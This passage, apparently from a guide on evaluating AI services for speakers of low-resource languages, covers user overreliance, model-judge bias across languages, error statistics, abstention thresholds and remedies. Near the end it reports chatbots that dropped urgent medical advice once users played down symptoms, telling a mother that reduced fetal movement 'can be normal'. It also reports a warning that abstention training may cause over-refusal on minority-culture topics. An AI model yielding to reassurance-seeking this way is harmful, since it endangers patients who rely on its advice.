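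These health workers were trained in the topics they were asked about, so an untrained villager would presumably catch fewer mistakes. Wadhwa and colleagues found no significant effect of education among the health workers, and they had no comparison group. The study is good evidence that people with limited schooling and no experience of chatbots can rely heavily on wrong advice, but it doesn't show that they do so more than other people.

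Other research suggests that some users might trust AI even when it is wrong. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Indian health workers often treated AI output as infallible, and *ASHABot* (2024) cites work linking low digital literacy to overreliance on new technology. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who knew more about chatbots were more likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, while those who trusted it more were less likely to.

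Whether confidence falls with accuracy also depends on whether people can check the answer. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), researchers secretly replaced a helpful assistant with one that gave wrong answers. Accuracy fell to about 20% on questions where participants had not watched the relevant part of the video, yet their confidence in their answers stayed fairly stable. When people do check an AI's reasoning, they notice fewer flaws if it sounds confident, according to *Critical or Compliant?* (2025).

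There is also evidence that people become more careful when accuracy falls. The 577-person experiment in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) used an AI that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the diagrams it drew. People who saw more errors used it less. They may not react this way to errors that are harder to spot than a faulty diagram, such as a wrong fertiliser dose.

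In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, and 85% said they checked answers against another source, most often Google. The share was 92% among those who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources, and 81% among the rest. However, 85% of respondents had gone beyond secondary school and 95% were under 35. The survey also counted anyone who reported checking at all, so it doesn't show what share of answers people check. Users with slow or weak connections were slightly less likely to report checking, though this difference could be due to chance.

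Caution can also lead people to reject correct AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how tutors and members of the public judged teaching examples when given an AI's suggested labels. When the AI was right, the tutors were wrong 21% of the time and the members of the public 13%.

The evidence of overreliance comes from small samples, but it is based on what people chose when the advice was wrong, whereas the Kenyan and Nigerian survey asked well-educated people about their habits. A team launching a service for first-time users should therefore expect overreliance until its own tests show otherwise.

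### Listening instead of reading

A caller can't reread a spoken answer or scan it for mistakes. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared people who read an AI's answers with people who heard them. In one case, listeners missed that a 72-second story broke an instruction, though readers could check this at a glance. The paper suggests, only as a hypothesis, that readers have an advantage with content they can verify. It measured which answers people preferred, not whether they would act on them.

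Blind people have the most experience of relying on spoken AI output. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites a study in which blind and low-vision people who accepted a recognition program's output were almost as certain when it was wrong as when it was right. But in *Say It My Way* (2026), blind users took more care when the stakes were high, and preferred to ask a sighted person or compare several AI tools for medicine labels and medical reports. A farmer calling from a basic phone may be just as cautious but can't open a second app to check the answer.

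### Testing the signal and the response together

None of these studies measured both a system's confidence and its users' reliance in the same low-resource language. None compared how people with and without schooling responded to the same wrong answers, or how often callers and readers acted on them. No one has measured the calibration of the strongest commercial models in African languages either. Grimbly cites a test of stated confidence in 15 leading models, but it used only English questions.

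A team can fill part of this gap for its own service by showing or playing real answers, including some that experts have marked as wrong, to members of each group and asking what they would do next. The answers should keep the service's exact wording, voice and channel. Before anyone leaves, the team must point out and correct every wrong answer, as Wadhwa and colleagues did.

Suppose 30 of every 100 answers a group receives are wrong and people act on 70% of firm answers. The table shows how many wrong answers they would act on under different conditions. The figures are invented.

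| | People act on 65% of hedged answers | People act on 20% of hedged answers |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot hedges on 15 of the 30 errors | 20.3 | 13.5 |
| The chatbot hedges on 27 of the 30 errors | 19.7 | 7.5 |

Better hedging by the chatbot prevents six harmful answers in a hundred if people heed the hedges, but fewer than one if they mostly ignore them. The team should also count how many correct answers people reject, because a chatbot that hedged on everything would do well in this table while making its good answers useless.

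## Grading the answers and judging whether a gap is real

A ten-point gap in scores between two languages can come from the chatbot, the graders or chance. A grader who is more lenient in Hausa than in English can hide a real gap, and a test with only 20 questions per language can easily show a gap by chance when none exists. A team should check for both problems before using the scores to decide whether to launch.

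### Local experts, bilingual reviewers and model judges

Local experts, such as a nurse from the district, know which advice people there can follow. But if one expert grades the Hausa answers and another grades the English ones, a difference in strictness between them will look like a difference between languages. Bilingual reviewers avoid this problem by grading both. They may read a detail they remember from the English answer into the Hausa one, so they should grade the Hausa answer first. Model judges are much cheaper and faster than either group, but a team has to find out how well they grade in each language.

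*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five model judges with six local, bilingual clinicians in Rwanda. Both groups graded answers that models and other clinicians gave to 524 questions from community health workers, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. A model judge counted as matching the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs.

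| Model judge | Criteria matched in English, out of 11 | Change in distance from clinicians in Kinyarwanda |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | 0.05 points further, harsher |
| MedGemma | 3 | 0.24 points further, more lenient |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 0.12 points further, harsher |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 0.10 points further, more lenient (possibly chance) |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | 0.13 points closer, harsher |

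The paper's discussion section reports one match for GPT-5 instead of two. GPT-5 scored answers lower than the clinicians did on eight criteria, and Gemini scored them higher on eight. All five judges gave nearly every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, although the clinicians saw bias in some answers. A team relying on these judges would have concluded that there was no bias to fix.

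The changes in the judges' scoring in Kinyarwanda matter most for measuring a gap. GPT-5 would have made the Kinyarwanda answers look worse than they were, and MedGemma would have made them look better. A judge that is equally harsh in both languages distorts the gap less, because the difference between the languages remains. A simple average of all five judges matched the clinicians on only one criterion, but it differed from them by about the same amount in both languages. A weighted average matched them on five criteria.

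Claude and Gemini also favoured longer answers much more than the clinicians did, despite instructions in the prompt not to. This bias could hide the main fault found in the 2026 election audit, where Spanish answers were at least as long as English ones but left out more details.

The clinicians were an imperfect standard too. Two of them scored each answer independently, then discussed any scores that differed by more than one point. They failed to agree on 18 cases, which the researchers dropped. Even after these discussions, average agreement between pairs of clinicians was only 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Model judges agreed more with each other (0.53) than with clinicians (0.22), so agreement among several model judges is weak evidence that they are right.

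The clinicians earned about $9.17 for each answer they graded, while Claude, the most expensive AI judge, cost about 12 cents per answer in Kinyarwanda. Grading 200 answers from each of six groups would cost about $11,000 with one clinician per answer and about $150 with Claude. Most teams will therefore want to use an AI judge for part of the work.

### Why HealthBench found a closer match

Model judges did better on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. Williams and colleagues cite its finding that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria examined, and suggest that the rubrics explain much of the difference in results. HealthBench has criteria written for each case, such as whether the answer gives the right medicine and dose, and the judge marks each one as met or not met. The Rwandan rubric applies the same 11 broad criteria to every answer, and scoring "understanding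 of local context" from 1 to 5 requires much more judgement.

The two studies also defined a match differently. HealthBench uses macro-F1, which *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains as the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met":

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For "not met", precision is the share of the judge's "not met" marks that are right, and recall is the share of truly unmet criteria that the judge catches. Averaging the two scores prevents a judge from scoring well by marking everything as met.

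*MeditronFO* (2026) applied this measure to 29,511 HealthBench judgements, each with labels from two to five physicians. The open model Gemma-4-31B agreed with the physicians slightly more (0.698) than they agreed with one another (0.672), but both scores are well below the maximum of 1.

Nobody has shown how much of the difference comes from the rubric, because the studies also used different judges and answers. Still, a specific checklist is the safer choice. For the mother who asked about her dehydrated child, an expert could write "tells her to go to the clinic today" and "does not advise waiting". A judge can check those points much more easily than it can rate the answer's safety from 1 to 5.

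The team should also use the same judge throughout. When *MeditronFO* replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemma as the judge, one model's score fell by 6.4 points on HealthBench's consensus criteria. But Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the case-specific criteria, so adding a constant to every score would not make the two judges' scores comparable.

### How model judges change between languages

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on the same answers in 23 languages, using professional human translations. Average scores from four general judges differed between languages by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. Hindi and Hebrew answers got the highest scores, while Italian, French and Spanish answers were near the bottom. Two stronger judges showed the same pattern, with differences of 0.55 to 1.28 points. In general, the less text a language has on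 the web, the higher the judges scored its answers. A real gap of half a point between English and Hindi answers could therefore disappear from the scores.

Developers usually check a judge by testing whether it picks the better of two answers in the same language, and many judges do so more than 90% of the time in most languages. This test doesn't detect whether a judge scores one language more generously than another. If a judge adds half a point to both Hindi answers, it still picks the better one.

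Newer judges are far more consistent when they only have to decide whether an answer is correct. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) gave judges multiple-choice questions with a proposed answer, in English and 22 other languages. GPT-6.1's verdicts matched its English ones 97.8% of the time. Jev, a cheaper model that outputs a probability instead of text, matched its English verdicts 93.4% of the time, but only 77.5% in Yoruba.

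Jev's mistakes would hide a gap, because it accepted wrong answers in low-resource languages after rejecting them in English. This happened with about one wrong answer in six (8.25% of all proposed answers, half of which were wrong), compared with one in fifty for GPT-6.1. Qwen3.8-27B mostly made the opposite mistake and rejected correct answers, which would exaggerate a gap. GPT-6.1 cost 82 cents per 1,000 verdicts and Jev less than three cents, so a team would save almost nothing by choosing Jev for a launch test.

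GPT-6.1 was much less reliable at rating the quality of free-form responses. Across 47 language varieties, the correlation between its ratings and people's was only 0.30, and the other two judges did about the same. A team can reasonably use a strong judge to compare an answer with an expert's reference answer, but shouldn't use its quality ratings to compare languages.

LLM judges may also favour machine-translated text. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) found that GPT-4o's bias towards such text was strongest in low-resource languages. A service that writes answers in English and machine-translates them into Hausa could therefore get better marks than one whose answers sound natural to Hausa speakers.

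Researchers often skip the check that would reveal these problems. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges outside English or in several languages. Eight never compared the judge with human ratings or reference labels, or even tested its consistency. Others checked it in only some of their languages, and one used only English ratings to check a judge meant for five languages.

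### Correcting a judge with a human-graded sample

A team can estimate a judge's mistakes and correct for them, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. People grade a sample of the answers that the judge has graded. The team then calculates the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, which is the share of wrong answers it rejects. The corrected accuracy is

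(share accepted + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The following figures are invented.

| | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 95% |
| Specificity | 90% | 60% |
| Share the judge accepts | 86.5% | 78.5% |
| Corrected with each language's own rates | 90% | 70% |
| Corrected with the English rates | 90% | 81% |

The measured gap is 8 points when the true gap is 20, because the judge marks 40% of the wrong Hausa answers as correct. If the team measures the judge's error rates only in English and uses them to correct the scores in both languages, the estimated gap is still only 9 points.

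*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions and found that a correction using one model's rates for both made the better model appear worse. The formula also becomes unstable when its denominator is small. For one of the models, the denominator was about 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the judge, and at 0 a judge's verdicts carry no information. The same arithmetic applies when comparing languages.

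The human-graded sample needs enough wrong answers to estimate specificity. If people grade 200 answers and 90% are correct, only 20 are wrong, and the margin of error is about 20 points. People can also grade the hardest cases. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that searches the web when its confidence is low and passes the answer to a person if its confidence stays low. The team has to set the confidence threshold using human grades in each language, because a judge's confidence may be less reliable in some languages.

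### The margin of error

Even perfect grading leaves the luck of which questions the team happened to ask. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for a 95% margin of error around an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent answers:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If a chatbot gets 90% of 105 answers right, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 105), or about 6 points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. For a group with only 20 answers and 70% accuracy, the margin is about 20 points, so the result is consistent with both a poor service and a good one.

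The difference between two scores has a wider margin of error than either score alone, because both are uncertain. In the election audit, GPT-5.5 scored 89% in English and 82% in Spanish on 150 answers each. If the two sets of answers were independent, the seven-point drop would have a margin of error of about eight points, so the drop could be due to chance.

The formula also assumes that each answer adds new information, which is often false. The audit's 900 ordinary answers in each language came from six models answering the same 150 questions, and models often get the same questions wrong. In the worst case, the six answers to a question would count as only one. Even then, the margin on the overall 16-point gap would rise from about 4 points to 11, so the gap is almost certainly real.

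Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the margin of error according to how strongly related answers are correlated. This made the margin 1.9 times as wide on a mathematics test that asks the same questions in many languages, and three times as wide on a reading test with several questions about each passage.

Answers from the same person are related too, so a team that records 20 calls from each of ten farmers has still tested only ten people. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) reanalysed 4,282 speech recordings from only 105 people. When they treated every recording as independent, the combined effect of race and gender appeared to be greater than the sum of their separate effects. When they first averaged the results for each speaker, they no longer found good evidence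 of this.

Mistakes of this kind seem common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Messing that found that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If so, a reported margin of 6 points should be between 10 and 15.

### How many answers a comparison needs

Before the test, the team should decide how small a gap it needs to detect. Suppose it wants to tell 95% accuracy from 90%. It accepts a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists and wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. This second figure is the test's power. The number of answers needed from each group is

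*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 430

Smaller gaps take many more answers. Telling 95% from 92.5% takes nearly 1,500 per group.

The team can reduce this number by asking the same questions in both languages. Some questions are hard in any language, and if each language gets a different set, one may get more of the hard ones by chance. With matched questions, the team looks only at the questions where the results differ. Here is an invented example with 300 questions.

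| | Correct in Hausa | Wrong in Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in English | 264 | 18 |
| Wrong in English | 6 | 12 |

Accuracy is 94% in English and 90% in Hausa. If the team treated the answers as two unrelated sets of 300, the four-point gap would have a margin of error of 4.3 points and could be due to chance. The matched comparison has a margin of 3.2 points, so the interval around the gap excludes zero. Two unrelated sets would need about 560 questions each to be as precise.

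Matching works only when the same question has the same correct answer for both groups. It suits a health question asked in two languages, but not a question about planting dates asked in two districts.

The team can also ask each question several times, since a chatbot's answers vary. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, asking twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. Asking more times can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the variance from the choice of questions remains.

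### Severe errors that the test never finds

If experts check 300 answers given to one group and find no dangerous advice, the team can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate of dangerous answers is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The rule of three is a shortcut that estimates this upper limit on the rate by dividing 3 by the number of answers checked.

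If the group sends 10,000 questions a month, a rate just under 1% would mean almost 100 dangerous answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that the true rate could still be as high as 0.14% after 2,100 harmless answers. To get the upper limit below 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000 answers without a severe error for each group. If the team finds one severe error in 300 answers, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

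A grader who misses dangerous answers weakens the result further. If a model judge catches only half of them, finding none in 300 answers puts the upper limit on their rate at 2%, not 1%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test of whether a failure rate is below a chosen threshold. The test uses a small human-graded sample to estimate how often the judge is wrong, and makes the pass mark stricter to allow for uncertainty in that estimate. For rare errors, a team may learn more by also writing questions designed to provoke dangerous advice, but it should report those results separately because they don't estimate the rate in ordinary use.

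### False alarms among many groups

A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm becomes unreliable when a team repeats it for many groups. If a chatbot serves 20 groups equally well and the team tests each one separately, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With the 288 combinations of language, dialect, schooling and other factors counted earlier, the team would get about 14 false alarms on average.

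*evalci* (2026) describes software with two standard corrections for multiple comparisons. Holm's procedure limits the chance of even one false alarm. With 20 groups, the smallest p-value has to be at or below 0.05 ÷ 20, or 0.25%, the next at or below 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps the team reports. For either procedure, the team has to include every comparison it made, not only the interesting ones.

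These corrections also make real gaps easier to miss. Before a launch, missing a real gap is often worse than investigating a false one, so a group whose gap is significant only before correction should be retested with new questions. Retesting also gives a fairer estimate for the lowest-scoring group. If ten groups all have a true accuracy of 90% and each is tested on 100 answers, the lowest of the ten scores will average about 85% by chance alone.

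### Borrowing strength for small groups

Some groups are too small to supply hundreds of answers. For these groups, Herlihy and colleagues use structured regression, a three-step method that uses results from related groups to improve each estimate.

1. Calculate each group's raw score.
2. Fit a model that predicts this score from the group's characteristics. The prediction starts with an average and adds an effect for each trait, such as dialect or channel, and an adjustment for the group's particular combination of traits. It can also include other explanations, such as the length of a recording.
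3. Penalise every effect that differs from zero, and give more weight to groups with more data. The size of the penalty is chosen by testing how well the model predicts data it has not seen.

With no penalty, the model returns the raw scores. With a very large penalty, it gives every group the same score. The best penalty is usually in between.

Suppose an AI farm adviser's average accuracy is 90%, and that spoken questions lower it by 8 points and the northern dialect by 6. Adding the two effects predicts 76% accuracy for northern callers. If the team has graded only 15 answers to these callers and nine are right, the raw score is 60%. The statistical model might estimate 73%, because so few answers are weak evidence that the combination is unusually bad. With 500 answers and the same raw score, its estimate would be much closer to 60%.

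Herlihy and colleagues tested structured regression on hospital records of people with diabetes. They split a sample of 5,000 patients into 32 groups by race, age and gender, and nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 patients. Structured regression was substantially more accurate than the raw scores, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two older methods that pull raw scores towards an average did about equally well, so much of the benefit comes from pulling in extreme scores rather than from the details of the model.

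The method assumes that the answers are a fair sample from each group and that related groups resemble one another. If the service is really only 60% accurate for northern callers, an estimate of 73% makes it look safer than it is. The same happened with the speech recordings, where the method moved the estimates for Black men, the worst-served group, towards the average. A team should publish the raw score and the number of answers beside each estimate. If the launch depends on a particular group's result, the team needs to collect more answers from that group.

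Regression can also account for how difficult each question is. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes models that estimate this difficulty. It also distinguishes accuracy on the test questions from accuracy on similar questions that users might ask. A launch decision depends on accuracy on users' questions, which is harder to estimate.

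### When groups ask different questions

A gap can be statistically significant even if the chatbot treats both groups equally, because one group may ask harder questions. As in the earlier example, the gap may disappear once the team reweights both groups to the same mix of easy and hard questions.

According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, such reweighting is valid only if cases with the same recorded characteristics have the same chance of each outcome in both groups. In US census data, reweighting considerably reduced the differences between racial and ethnic groups in how well a model predicted income. The differences in predicting public health insurance coverage mostly remained.

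Answering "When should I plant maize?" may be a very different task for a chatbot in two districts if only one has a published planting calendar. Reweighting by topic would still leave a gap, and the team would have to find out whether missing information or a faulty system caused it.

A poor model can also pass this check. Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of health questions and 50% of planting questions correctly, whoever asks. If 60% of group C's questions are about planting, the chatbot answers only 68% of the group's questions correctly, yet the adjusted gap is zero. But the developer may have neglected planting because few people in group A ask about it, and group C suffers most from that choice. The adjustment shows that the team should work on planting advice rather than on how the chatbot responds to group C, but it doesn't make 68% accuracy acceptable.

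The team must also avoid adjusting for the problem it wants to measure. Reweighting by spelling quality would remove the effect of untidy writing, which may be why people with little schooling get worse answers. The team can reasonably adjust for topic and urgency, because they describe what the person needs to know, but a fair comparison should leave in the effects of spelling, dialect and channel, which describe how the person asks.

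## Narrowing a gap and monitoring it after launch

Once a team has confirmed that a gap is real, it can use the earlier tests to find the cause and choose a remedy.

| What the tests show | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
| The model answers correctly in English but not in the user's language | Translate the question, or use a stronger model |
| The model gets local facts wrong in every language | Give it vetted local documents |
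| The model does well with a human transcript but not with the recogniser's | Use a better recogniser, or record more speech |
| The model does well only when the question contains every detail | Have it ask for the missing detail |
| The model is still wrong on some questions but signals low confidence | Withhold those answers and transfer the user to a person |

Each remedy brings errors of its own, so the team has to retest every group after applying one.

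### Translating into English and back

A service can translate each question into English, have the model answer in English and translate the answer back. *No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared asking questions directly with translating them first on Global-MMLU, the exam used for Anthropic's language scores. The table shows the accuracy of the open model DeepSeek-v3.1.

| Language | Asked directly | Translated into English first |
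|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 61.6% |
| Swahili | 71.7% | 79.2% |
| Sinhala | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Bengali | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| Spanish | 86.4% | 86.8% |
| Chinese | 86.4% | 86.0% |

Translating questions into English produces large gains only where the model was weak. The exam results probably overstate these gains, because the questions were originally written in English and translating them back partly restores the original wording. The answers are single letters, so the exam doesn't test the translation of a reply into the user's language, which can change a dose or a unit.

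Translation may also leave much of a gap. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) reports that translation raised a Llama model's accuracy on Romanian claims from 18% to 51%, compared with 80% in English. On Telugu quiz questions, machine translation reduced performance more than speech recognition errors did. A team should therefore compare results with and without translation in each language, and repeat the comparison when it changes models, because a model that already answers well in Yoruba has little to gain from translation.

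### Retrieval from vetted documents

When the model lacks local facts, the service can search a collection of approved documents and give the model the best passages along with the question. But the search can itself create a gap. *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (Reza, Maria and Nimi, 2026) tested search methods on 2,882 passages from Bangladeshi farming publications. Dense retrieval, a common method that compares texts by meaning instead of exact words, placed the right passage in its top ten for 97.0% of formally worded safety questions but only 9.3% of farmers' everyday questions. For example, a farmer might describe yellowing leaves when the document names the tungro virus.

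Reza and colleagues counted a search as successful only if it found one particular passage. Some of the searches they counted as failures may have found other useful text, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Combining dense retrieval with keyword search gave the best overall result, 53.9%.

One remedy can also stop another from working. When the researchers translated the questions into English but left the documents in Bengali, the success rate of keyword search fell from 50.6% to 0.4%. A team that adds translation has to check what language its search tool receives.

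Finding the right passage doesn't guarantee a better answer. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on a phone and searches 87 guideline documents. Its search tool ranked third of seven and performed close to much larger online systems. But on Kenyan patient cases, the phone's small language model gave 28% of the key facts with the retrieved passages and 33% without them.

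Changing the instructions helped much more. The new instructions told the model that it was addressing a clinician and should give the first steps of treatment before suggesting a referral. The share of answers that offered little more than advice to see a doctor fell from 33% to 3%, and the share of key facts included in answers rose from 14% to 28%. But potentially harmful answers also rose, from 12.8% to 15.7%. A model judge produced all these scores, so clinicians still need to confirm them.

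The documents also need upkeep. Collis and colleagues report that most of the good farming material was available only in English, often left out important local crops, and took continuous manual work to find, check and update. The farm-adviser teams duplicated much of this work, and a shared collection could avoid that duplication.

### New data and better speech recognition

A team can also train the model on new examples. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) tuned Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B on more than 36,000 question-and-answer pairs about maternal health in Nigeria, but its overall score on 100 questions rose by only 4.9%. In Ren's tests, replacing the phone's model with one about eight times as large raised the share of key facts by 14 points and roughly halved the rate of harmful answers. A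 team with a reliable connection should probably try a larger model before it collects training data.

If no speech recogniser handles a language, collecting recordings may be the only way to start, but checking them takes time. One team had validated only 76 of the 275 hours of Gikuyu speech it had collected.

A language model can also correct a speech recogniser's transcripts. Hao and colleagues tested this on West Frisian sentences that had never been online, so the model could not have memorised them. GPT-5.1 cut the word error rate from 21.1% to 13.8%. It improved 55% of the transcripts and made 7.5% worse. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, made almost no improvement. The recordings came from four men in a speech laboratory, and callers in a market would be harder to transcribe.

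### Asking for a missing detail

A clarifying question helps when the user has left out something the answer depends on. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) studies an Indian WhatsApp service that screens people for a breathing-exercise programme and asks up to three clarifying questions before it decides. Many users know their pills only by colour and shape. If the questions don't establish what someone is taking, the service should refer them to a clinician instead of guessing.

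Over two rounds of testing, the share of correct decisions rose from 86% to 92%, and the number of people wrongly admitted fell from four to none. The developers also changed the chatbot's instructions between rounds, so these results don't show that the clarifying questions caused the improvement. Clarifying questions help only if the model understands the replies. MedGemma, Google's open medical model, repeatedly missed Hindi phrases such as "only for a week" that decided whether someone was eligible. On a phone line, each question also adds a chance that the speech recogniser will get a reply wrong or that the caller will hang up.

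### How abstention can widen a gap

Abstention looks like the safest remedy. The usual method is to set a confidence threshold and withhold every answer below it. Here is an invented example with 100 questions from each of two groups and one threshold for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with no threshold | 90 | 70 |
| Answers kept | 80 | 60 |
| Kept and right | 78 | 45 |
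| Kept and wrong | 2 | 15 |
| Withheld, but right | 12 | 25 |
| Withheld and wrong | 8 | 15 |

With the threshold, accuracy among the answers given rises from 90% to 97.5% for A and from 70% to 75% for B, so the gap grows from 20 points to 22.5. Before the threshold, B got 30 wrong answers per 100 questions asked and A got 10, which is three times as many for B. Afterwards, B gets 15 and A gets 2, which is 7.5 times as many.

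The absolute gap in errors per question instead narrows from 20 to 13, because the threshold removes more errors from B than from A. But B also loses 25 right answers to avoid 15 wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the 40 people whose questions go unanswered.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in five image and text tasks. In one task, a model judged whether a sentence followed from another. When it answered only the half of cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. In a task on hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell.

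To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each answer a margin, which is its confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. At a threshold *t*, accuracy is

(share of margins at or above *t*) ÷ (share at or above *t* + share at or below −*t*)

For many symmetric, roughly bell-shaped distributions of margins, raising the confidence threshold increases a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and reduces it if it starts below. In a group below 50%, the margin at the centre of the distribution is negative, so the most confident answers are mostly wrong. Raising the threshold removes the less confident answers and leaves these mostly wrong ones.

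They first narrowed the accuracy gap by training models to do as well as possible on whichever group was worst off. Abstention then improved accuracy at a similar rate for every group. This method requires group labels in the training data. The models were much simpler than today's chatbots, so the arithmetic still applies to chatbots but the percentages don't.

Current systems can also be unfair by passing more correctly answered requests to a person in some languages than in others. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages to three commercial systems and applied a confidence threshold of 0.9. OpenAI's system handled 59% of the English requests automatically, 36% of the Swahili ones and 27% of the Javanese ones. Among the requests each system handled automatically, the error rate was at most 8.2%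 in every language. But OpenAI's system would have passed 32% of all Swahili requests to a person even though its answer was correct, compared with 22% of all English requests.

Training a model to abstain carries the same risk. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested models adapted to French or Greek on mathematics problems, some of them unsolvable. When warned that some problems were unsolvable, the models abstained more in the language they had been adapted to, both when they should have and when they shouldn't have. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) warns that training models to abstain could make them refuse more often on topics linked to minority cultures and low-resource languages.

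### Separate thresholds for each group

The team could give each group its own threshold. If it raised B's threshold until 95% of the kept answers were right, perhaps only 20 would remain, 19 of them right. The accuracy gap would shrink to 2.5 points, but B would get 19 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 78 for A. Lowering B's threshold would give the group more answers but also more errors.

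The same trade-off appears in real systems. When Yao and colleagues set each language's threshold to aim for a 5% error rate, the share of requests that the three systems handled was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than the average for the other languages.

One objection to separate thresholds is that they treat people differently because of their group, even when the system is equally confident about their questions. That may be unlawful for some characteristics, such as race. The counterargument is that the same confidence figure corresponds to different error rates in different languages. In a smaller test of OpenAI's system, the threshold that kept errors within 5% ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages.

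Separate thresholds also have practical problems. Software is poor at identifying people with little schooling, so a threshold for them would often apply to the wrong people. Each threshold also needs graded examples. About half of the thresholds that Yao and colleagues fitted missed the 5% target on new requests. With 300 graded examples per language, a stricter method could guarantee the target with 90% confidence in 63% and 55% of trials on two of the systems, but in only 11% on OpenAI's.

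Translation may be a better first step. Among requests that a system got right in both English and another language, the English version met the 0.9 threshold 8.6 to 11.7 points more often. When the researchers first translated the other languages into English, the difference fell to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. The requests were originally in English, which may have helped, but the improvement remained even for the translations least like the original wording.

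### Transferring people to staff

Withholding an answer protects someone only if they can get help elsewhere. Suppose group B sends 10,000 questions a month and the system transfers 40% of them to staff instead of answering. At five minutes each, those 4,000 transfers take 333 hours a month, which requires about two full-time employees who speak B's language. With only one, half the transfers would go unanswered, or a fifth of all B's questions.

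Software can also fail to connect users to a human during the transfer. Mittal and colleagues found that a Kenyan health chatbot could end a conversation when the user wrote "thanks", even with an emergency unresolved. Its referral to a clinician also closed the session, so the user's next message went to an automated menu. In one simulated conversation, that message was about "voices telling me to harm the baby". After changes to the model's instructions failed to fix these faults, the developers changed the software to keep the concern open and send the conversation to a human queue.

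### Testing with simulated users

This October 2026 study covered three WhatsApp services: the Kenyan diabetes and lifestyle coaching chatbot for women, the Indian screening service, and a hearing-support chatbot in South Africa. Each ran on two models, MedGemma and either ChatGPT or Claude. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, simulated the users for up to ten turns. The simulated users, which local teams had checked against real conversations, included parents short of time and women who couldn't afford the recommended food. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the conversations using criteria from local experts.

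The chatbots recognised emergencies at first but often withdrew their advice when the user played down the symptoms. In one conversation, a woman 32 weeks pregnant said her baby was moving less, and the Kenyan chatbot correctly treated this as urgent. When she replied that she had felt a couple of small movements earlier and that babies sleep a lot, the chatbot told her this "can be normal". The Kenyan chatbot initially kept to its advice in only two of nine such scenarios, but did so in all nine after the developers revised its instructions and software.

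The fix was less complete in South Africa. A parent described signs of meningitis in a child and asked whether they could wait until morning. The revised chatbot refused seven times to reassure the parent, but it never recommended anything more urgent than going to a clinic or pharmacy "soon".

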